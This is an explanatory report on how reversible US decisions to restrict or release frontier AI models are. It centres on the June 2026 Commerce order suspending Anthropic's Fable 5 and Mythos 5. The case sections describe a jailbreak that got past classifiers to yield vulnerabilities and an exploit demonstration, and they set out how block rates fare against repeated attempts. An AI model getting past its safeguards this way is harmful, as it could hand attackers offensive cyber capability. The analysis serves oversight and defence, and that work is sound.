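# How reversible are government decisions to restrict or release frontier AI models?

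## What governments can restrict, and what counts as reversing it

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments have begun to decide who may use such models. American officials do this mainly through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Some of their decisions have lasted only weeks. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two models made by the American developer Anthropic, and two weeks later it eased the restriction on one of them.

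A government may later want to release a model it restricted, or withdraw one it allowed to be released. How far it can do either depends on the law and, often more, on where copies of the model have gone in the meantime. The United States faced the same problem before AI when it tightened and loosened controls on encryption software, communications satellites and high-performance computers, and the effects of those decisions can be traced over decades.

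### Weights, hosted access and open release

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. There are billions of them, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Whoever holds a copy can also alter it, including by weakening its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks).

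Most users of the leading American models never hold a copy. They have hosted access, which means they send prompts over the internet to a model running on computers that belong to its developer or a cloud company, and receive its answers. They see neither the weights nor the source code, which the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats as legally as well as technically important. Because every request passes through the host, the host can end access by refusing requests. Anthropic did so within hours of the June 2026 order.

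Some effects of releasing a hosted model remain after it is switched off. Users keep the answers they have already received, and some may have used them for distillation, which means training another model on one model's answers to a very large number of questions. The shutdown also disrupts customers, since many companies have software that sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for such connections in sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, where withdrawing a model can interrupt work that nobody realizes depends on it.

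An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer can take down the download page, but that stops only later downloads. Copies already made sit on machines that the developer does not control and mostly could not list. Neither the developer nor a government can delete those copies by command, so publication cannot be reversed. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, treats worldwide distribution as practically impossible to contain once weights are public. A theft or leak can suddenly put a hosted model in the same position.

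### The American legal tools

The US government's main instrument is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system through detailed regulations. Unlike earlier export statutes, the Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, so the power to control does not lapse if Congress doesn't renew it.

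The Act's definition of "export", in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), includes both sending an item out of the country in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second a deemed export. An individual is a foreign person unless they are a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups. An American AI company may therefore need a licence to show controlled source code to an engineer in its own office who is on a work visa.

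The Bureau ordinarily controls exports through its Commerce Control List, which covers more than 3,000 kinds of item (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*). Exporters need a licence to send these items to some or all destinations. A licence is the easiest permission to take back in law, because Congress expressly empowered Commerce to attach conditions to licences and to suspend or revoke them. Getting a licence is slower. Congress said officials should generally decide within 30 days, but only in a "sense of Congress", which does not bind them.

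Officials can act quickly by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or a comment period. Bullock and colleagues cite the Bureau's letter of August 26, 2022, which immediately required the chip designer Nvidia to have a licence to export certain chips to China and Russia. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2008), the exporter must halt even a shipment already in transit, and the notice can cover items that are not on the control list. Commerce can reverse a letter just as quickly by sending another. Its second letter to Anthropic in June 2026 stated that "a license will no longer be required" for exports of one model to listed organisations.

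That speed comes with secrecy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government does not publish these letters, though they often precede broader public restrictions. Other companies therefore learn little about what would prompt a similar letter or get one lifted.

A published rule binds the whole industry. An agency normally gives notice, takes comments and then waits 30 days before the rule takes effect, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can shorten this process. On October 17, 2023, it announced new limits on AI chips, waived the waiting period and had the rule in force within days. A later administration can withdraw a rule through the same process. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind a previous administration's rule covering model weights.

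Legislation moves more slowly. Bullock and colleagues warned in 2024 that substantial federal legislation on AI might be months or years away. Even the Remote Access Security Act, a much narrower bill to extend export controls to cloud services, has taken months. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and the lobbying group FDD Action was still endorsing it as a bill on June 25 (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Repeal needs the same votes as enactment, so a restriction that Congress writes into law stays in force even if Commerce changes its mind. Courts can also undo a control. Eleven days after the June 2026 order, a litigant asked a federal court to find that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

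That lawsuit depends on a gap in the Act. Congress wrote it to cover things that move, and it is unclear what moves when a model is hosted. Rozenshtein argues that weights fit the definition of technology best, but they stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the developer's own foreign staff. He also considers whether the model's answers could count, since the regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a controlled cyberweapon might qualify. That theory would justify blocking some answers more readily than blocking a whole model.

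The Bureau's own past positions weigh against the broadest theory, which is that access itself is an export. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, the Bureau has treated cloud services as outside its authority in advisory opinions since 2009. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the Bureau explained in 2016 that technology is not released just because someone could access it. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Commerce can reply that distillation makes access nearly as good as possession. That argument has some force when a rival laboratory sends millions of queries, but very little when applied to an ordinary user. The House vote also suggests that most legislators thought the Bureau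 needed a new power.

Open-weight models raise a different legal difficulty. Bullock and colleagues note that export regulations generally do not cover software that its maker has made available to the public without restriction. Publishing a model therefore tends to end the government's legal and practical control over it at the same time.

### Foreign availability

An export control keeps a product from a buyer only if the buyer cannot get something as good elsewhere. Congress found in the 2018 Act that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are generally less effective, and it told Commerce to set up a process for assessing such cases. Officials call this condition foreign availability, and the Bureau of Industry and Security uses four criteria to assess it. The item must be available in fact to the target country, meaning that the country produces it or can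 obtain it from a third country. It must also come from a non-US source, be of comparable quality, and be available in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective.

The criteria suit machine tools better than models. Quantity hardly matters for software, since one download can be copied any number of times. The assessment depends almost entirely on comparable quality, which varies with the use. A foreign model some months behind may work well for customer service but be useless for finding flaws in a well-defended network. A government could therefore be right that its control still denies something important, even if critics are right that most customers have already found a substitute.

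Foreign availability is one result of diffusion, the spread of a capability beyond its first holders by copying, sale, theft or independent development. Export officials can slow diffusion by some of these routes, but they have no authority over a foreign laboratory that develops the same capability independently.

### Three tests of a reversal

A government that announces a reversal may have changed only the legal text. Legal reversal means changing or withdrawing the order, rule or law. Practical reversal means that users actually lose or regain access. Lasting effects are whatever remains afterwards, such as copies of the model, lost markets, rival suppliers, precedents, or products that engineers weakened to comply with a rule that no longer exists.

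All three apply both to lifting a restriction and to reimposing one. Suppose Commerce lifts a licence requirement on a hosted model. The legal reversal is complete when Commerce sends the letter. The practical reversal takes until the developer restores the service and customers reconnect their software, and by then some customers may have moved to a supplier outside Commerce's authority. If Commerce later reimposes the requirement, the host can comply the same evening, but users will still have the answers they received and any copies they distilled from the model. If the developer had published the weights in between, Commerce might still find a legal basis for a new order, but the order would not retrieve the copies already downloaded. The 2008 rule on goods in transit illustrates the difference, because an exporter can stop a crate that is still on a ship but not a download that has finished.

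### The economics of irreversible choice

Economists worked out in the 1970s why a decision that nobody can undo deserves a stricter standard. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by the French economist Claude Henry in the same year studied choices that permanently alter the natural environment. The standard illustration, set out in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, is a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. The owner knows what crops will earn but not what the forest is worth, and will learn more by the next period. In the OECD's example, if the forest turns out to be valuable, an owner who has waited gets 320 by preserving it and 140 by clearing it. If it turns out to be poor, preserving it brings 60 and clearing it still brings 140. Waiting lets the owner choose the better option in either case, which clearing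 the forest at the start would rule out.

Quasi-option value is the expected gain from keeping that choice open until the information arrives. It gives a reason to delay only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a prospect of learning more. It applies even to a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about average outcomes. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) tested Henry's version in a laboratory and found strong support for it. Subjects who expected more information later took less irreversible positions at the start.

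The condition is short enough to write down. In the two-period version of Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, an irreversible step is worth taking now only if

V > a × q × L

where V is the first-period gain from acting over waiting, q is the probability of later wishing to reverse, L is the loss from being unable to, and a is a discount for the delay. Someone who ignores the chance to learn, and expects the step to pay on average in the later period, asks only that V be above zero. The right-hand side is the extra hurdle.

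The argument can be applied to a frontier model over two periods, with no discounting. Access to the model is worth 10 a period. There is a 0.2 probability that the model is dangerous, in which case it does harm of 40 in each period that people can use it. Everyone learns whether it is dangerous after the first period. Expected harm is 8 a period, so the expected net value of access is 2 a period.

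If the government allows an irrevocable release, it gets 2 in each period. If it allows hosted access that it can withdraw, it also gets 2 in period one, but in period two it acts on what it has learned. There is a four in five chance that the model is safe and access yields 10; otherwise the government shuts it off and gets 0, so period two averages 8. If the government withholds the model for period one, it gets 0 in that period and then the same average of 8 in period two.

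| Choice in period one | No substitute | Equal substitute in period two |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable release | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Hosted release, withdrawn if dangerous | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Being able to withdraw the model is worth 6 here, the difference in value between hosted and irrevocable release. This equals Graham-Tomasi's hurdle, which is a 0.2 chance of being stuck with a net loss of 30 (a harm of 40 minus a benefit of 10). Irrevocable release gains only 2 in the first period, which is less than the hurdle, so even a complete delay is better. The ability to withdraw has this value even though the government never uses it in four cases out of five.

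The right-hand column adds diffusion, meaning that an equally capable model with the same dangers appears in period two from a source outside the government's reach. The government's legal powers are unchanged, but people can now use the capability whatever it decides, so period two is worth 2 in every row. Hosted release is then no better than irrevocable release, and a government that waited has lost the 2 that early access would have brought. If the substitute is only a possibility, the value of hosted release falls linearly from 10 to 4 as the chance rises from zero to one. Leaked copies of the government's own model would have the same effect.

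The example assumes that the truth comes out whether or not anyone uses the model, which favors waiting. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the opposite case, using genetically modified organisms as the illustration, and shows that the argument for holding back can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information. If only use reveals a model's danger, a government that waits has learned nothing by period two, and its total drops from 8 to 2, below the total for irrevocable release. Hosted access still totals 10, because it allows people to learn from use without giving up control. Real models probably fall between the two cases, since testers find some dangers before release and users find others.

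These numbers overstate the value of hosted release because they leave out any damage from an attack in period one that continues after the model is withdrawn. They are also based on a fairly low chance of danger. If that chance is above 0.25, the expected harm in period one exceeds the benefit, and waiting is better even if access can be shut off completely.

In the example, the only loss from restriction is the benefits forgone while it lasts. The OECD chapter warns, using climate policy as its case, that both options in a decision can have irreversible effects. If a one-period delay drove away enough customers to halve the later value of access, waiting would be worth 4, the same as irrevocable release.

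The largest simplification is the assumption that everyone learns the truth and that the government then acts on it. In June 2026 the administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether a reported jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, was a grave danger or a minor flaw that other public models shared. The power to shut off a model is of little use to officials who cannot tell when to use it. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses the case for building up governments' institutional capacity now, while future AI's capabilities and risks are still deeply uncertain.

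## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the general public, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic had started that project in April so that defenders of critical software could repair flaws before models of similar ability became common (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). For most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

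Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for anything that could help an attacker. When a classifier flags an exchange, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

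At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick gave no reason but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account. HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the requirement would last until Commerce revised or rescinded it in another letter.

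Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American citizens, whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed online.

Commerce never published the order. Its terms became public because Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

### Eighteen days under the order

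More than 80 security specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, soon signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On June 18 a bipartisan group of four House members sent him twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo released as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked to see the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other models had the same ability, whether anyone had invited Anthropic to fix the problem first, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the requirement.

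On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge to vacate the order. Commerce lifted it a week later, so the court had little time to rule before then.

Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26 that removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's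 Mythos* (2026).

Commerce may have freed Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because officials were worried mainly about who could reach the underlying abilities. They knew the approved users of Mythos 5 by name, while anyone with an account could try to get past the safeguards on Fable 5.

The third letter, which came on June 30, ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, about 19 days after the shutdown.

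### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

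The order was much wider than that regulation's purpose. It covered Canadian lawyers and British hospitals as well as Russian spies, and Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the Bureau some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence services, but the firm knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person. Commerce could answer that a Chinese or Russian agent can open an account from any country, so a bar limited to listed countries would be easy to evade. But that argument would support better identity checks at least as strongly as it supports a worldwide ban.

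The House members pointed out that the section of the Act containing the interim-control provision also sets out an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies, and they asked whether Commerce had followed it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that an is-informed letter does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does. That describes how the Bureau handles such letters in general, but it does not settle whether the Bureau can use one to skip the process that Congress attached to emerging technologies.

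Lutnick's letter also named the models themselves, which Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never before treated as controlled technology. The withdrawn 2025 rule had covered model weights. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the regulations' exception for widely disseminated software might exempt Anthropic. It also argues that sanctions law would have been a weaker basis for the order, because Congress has barred sanctions on "informational materials". Legion LegalTech made a version of that argument in its complaint.

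### What Amazon found and what Anthropic tested

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. They had found a jailbreak of Fable 5 and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Others may also have raised concerns. Semafor mentions warnings from other companies, and *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) mentions reviewers at the National Security Agency.

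Officials have disclosed little about their evidence. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the government had described the problem only verbally. At the July hearing, Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee, adding that officials had evaluated the risks of the model's spread. Asked whether the Bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. S&P Global's account of his testimony includes no assessment findings.

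Anthropic has disclosed more, mostly in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It gave the tasks from Amazon's report to weaker models and found that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. On the single exploit, it lists eight models that could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5:

| Developer | Models that reproduced the exploit demonstration |
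|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three versions of Claude Opus (4.6 to 4.8), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.7 |

Every model Anthropic tried succeeded. Kimi K2.7's success is the most significant because it is an open-weight model from a Chinese company, so neither Anthropic nor Commerce can withdraw it. If the results are right, an attacker could already have obtained everything Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 by paying for some computing time.

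Anthropic's comparison of models doesn't show that the jailbreak was harmless. It used the flaws in Amazon's report, and a bypass that yields simple flaws on one attempt might yield harder ones on another. Anthropic states that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it does not describe how widely it searched. It also does not report how many attempts each weaker model needed or how much help each had.

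Anthropic's description of the finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" also fits the vulnerabilities better than the exploit. In a follow-up post on how its classifiers sort requests, Anthropic puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", a category it expects Fable 5 to block. Defenders do write such exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and a small model like Haiku 4.5 could write this one, but the classifiers still let through a kind of work they were supposed to block.

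### The new classifier and its cost

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier now blocks that method in more than 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

A 99 percent block rate is less secure against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the probability of getting through at least once in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors accounts for patterns of misuse, so the actual probability could be far lower. The calculation shows why the company uses several layers of defence and concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

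The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. The original safeguards were already strict. Anthropic's launch data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback to the weaker model in more than 95 percent of sessions, but that average includes a lot of use unrelated to security. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers saw much higher fallback rates on some technical work, reaching 100 percent on a benchmark called ProgramBench. Several testing organisations said they could not fully evaluate the model for this reason.

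Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This may be the most awkward fact for Commerce, because it would mean the government's own testers saw no general weakness in the protections in place when Lutnick signed the order. However, the public has only Anthropic's account of the verdict, without CAISI's test results or any qualifications CAISI may have attached.

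The same caution applies to the comparison tests, the 99 percent figure and the description of Amazon's finding as minor. All of them come only from Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute and had a strong reason to want its models back on sale. The 80 or more specialists who signed the open letter shared Anthropic's view of the danger, but their letter offered a professional opinion rather than further test results.

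### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government disagreed partly because they had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Software engineers have for years rated ordinary vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for AI with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

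- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the method.

Reviewers add the scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and assign CJS-0.

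Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then, before any other tool could, would rate as serious. The same discovery today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's severity on this scale therefore falls as other tools catch up, even if the model's behavior stays the same.

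The scale would probably give Amazon's report a very low rating. If eight other models could write the same exploit demonstration, the capability gain was small, perhaps zero. A government that accepted the draft scale would have had little reason to act on June 12, but it might not accept it. The main score depends on what a jailbreak has been shown to do, and an official who learns that someone has got past the safeguards may care more about what the next person will find. The government might also be wary because Anthropic led the drafting just after losing 19 days of sales.

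The scale could still help with reversals. If Commerce had named a level that triggers a restriction and another that ends it, Anthropic would have known what to fix, and outsiders could have checked whether officials applied the same standard to other developers.

### Whether the order was justified

The case for the order rests on the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. When officials learned that someone had breached the safeguards, they could not know at first how extensive the breach was. An order could take effect within hours, and they could reverse it with another letter. An attack on a power grid or a bank during a slower inquiry might have done irreversible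 damage.

The pause also led to a new classifier, which Anthropic had ready within 18 days and government researchers tested. The administration told Axios that the company had failed to respond seriously when the concerns first came up. If so, an order may have been the quickest way to get a serious response. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence, but both accounts could be true, since officials could have raised the concerns without showing the company enough to act on. The House members asked Lutnick, among other things, who had contacted whom and when.

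Much of this case depends on the jailbreak giving attackers something they lacked. Anthropic's tests suggest that it did not. If so, the shutdown took a useful tool away from its users while attackers could continue with Kimi K2.7 or GPT-5.5. Those users included defenders, and Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate security work. Commerce could also have asked for the fix first and issued the order only if necessary. Anthropic trained the classifier while the models were off, but it could have done so with them running.

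Anthropic warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The warning is self-interested, but it follows from Anthropic's claim, published before the dispute, that every current safeguard has some narrow weakness. A workable rule has to distinguish between weaknesses, but Lutnick's letter made no such distinction.

Secrecy also made it hard to rule out a political motive. Just Security noted that some observers suspected the administration of singling Anthropic out, because the company was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused Anthropic of endangering national security after it refused to drop its objections to the possible use of its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a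 supply chain risk in letters dated March 3, the first such designation of an American company, and Anthropic sued in two federal courts on March 9, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). In August a California judge found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. But on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's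 Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably agree to do so.

The California ruling makes it reasonable to suspect that the government targeted Anthropic, but it concerned a different department and a different dispute. Other facts count against the suspicion. The complaint came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and stood to lose business from a shutdown. Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI also held back general release of its GPT-5.6 Sol that month at the government's request. Because a request is milder than an order with criminal penalties, OpenAI's experience weakens the suspicion but does not rule it out.

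### Legal reversal and its conditions

Commerce reversed the order as easily, legally, as it had imposed it. Lutnick wrote in the June 30 letter that exports of either model no longer needed a licence. He based the decision on a new risk evaluation and commitments from Anthropic. According to Baran, the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

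Anthropic's more detailed published commitments say that when a new model materially advances abilities that matter for national security, the company will give chosen government partners early access to the model and its safeguards so that they can test both before broad release. Anthropic staff will work beside the government's evaluators. The company will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes independently. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. Some of these commitments continue work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

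Executive Order 14409, issued ten days before the shutdown, had already set up a way for developers to voluntarily give the government early access. After June 30, Anthropic had less choice, because Commerce could respond to a broken promise by restoring the licence requirement, which it had shown it could do in a single evening. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". The restriction had ended, but the government had gained influence over future models that it did not have on June 9.

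### Who got the models back

Access returned unevenly. The table shows who could use each model as the case went on.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General public | Project Glasswing partners |
| June 12, evening | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| July 1 | General public again | Approved US organisations only |
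| August 21 | General public | Approved organisations directly; business customers through a scanning tool |

Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's website and developer platform on July 1. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until Anthropic could re-enable it there. Apart from that delay and the stricter classifier, customers got the same product back. Nobody needed to recover any copies, because the weights had never left the host.

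Mythos 5 took longer to restore. The June 30 letter removed the licence requirement for everyone, yet Anthropic restored the model only to the American organisations that the government had approved four days earlier, as AP reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The other Glasswing partners, including all the foreign ones, still lacked access. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government to bring them back. The law no longer required permission, so Anthropic was doing this out of caution and because of its new commitments. Anthropic had also offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days. In July, Chatham House could only presume that the EU's access would be restored.

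By late summer more people could benefit from Mythos 5, though few could use it directly. On August 21 Anthropic let its business customers run the model inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests repairs. Customers see the findings and proposed patches but cannot give the model other instructions, such as asking it to write an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products with similar limits. Ten weeks after the order, Anthropic was still expanding direct access in collaboration with the US government, and who received it depended partly on the government's agreement. Organisations that protect critical infrastructure had priority.

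### What remained afterwards

The interruption was the most direct harm to users. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, who lost it for 19 days. Most could fall back on Opus 4.8, which limited the damage for individuals. Businesses also had to trace their connections to the two models and, as Greenberg Traurig pointed out, check whether their contracts and validation rules permitted a substitute. The firm expected some of that work to continue after the models returned, because any future frontier model could be restricted in the same way. It recommended that companies map which of their employees are foreign nationals and which systems those employees can reach.

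Allied governments learned that an American official could cut off a security tool overnight. Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, and Chatham House described attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" arrangement for access to the most advanced models. A foreign ministry or hospital that lost access now has a reason to keep a second supplier, even if it prefers Anthropic's model.

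Programmers who use Fable 5 are also subject to the stricter classifier. Anthropic has promised to refine it so that it blocks fewer harmless requests, so this effect is reversible in principle. But the effect does not depend on any letter from Commerce, and it outlasted the order that prompted it.

The order's most lasting effect may be the precedent it set. When Commerce withdrew the order, no court had endorsed the theory that access to a hosted model is an export, but Anthropic had complied within hours. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate if the executive order was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy through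 private letters to single companies, without rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, though he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

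## Government review before release, and proposed powers to recall models

The administration was already drafting rules on frontier releases when Kessler told Congress in July to expect more of them. President Trump had called for the rules in Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Reviewing a model before release avoids much of the difficulty of reversal because only the developer has the model at that point, but someone still has to decide when the review ends.

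### The June executive order

Most of the order concerns repairing government and other critical computer systems. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce a secret test and a voluntary procedure. The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

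The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials use it to set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides, after consulting others, whether a model is above it and therefore a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model would not be covered for being unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

The procedure has three steps:

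1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered.
2. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that the 30-day period ends when the partners get the model. Press reports often describe it instead as a wait before public release, as O'Brien (2026) does in the Associated Press article *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so a developer could follow every step and still leave it with the government and a few chosen companies indefinitely.

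Under the draft that circulated in May, laboratories would have shared their models at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). The president withdrew a more ambitious draft before signing this one, as the Hoover Institution notes. The signed order's period is 30 days, but it does not run to public release, so the public's wait may have shrunk by much less than 60 days, and the concession to industry may be smaller than it looks.

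The final clause of Section 3 says that the section does not authorize a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Trump would have struggled to impose one anyway, since the order, as Just Security observes, cites no statute that would support it. The clause limits only Section 3, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order's text.

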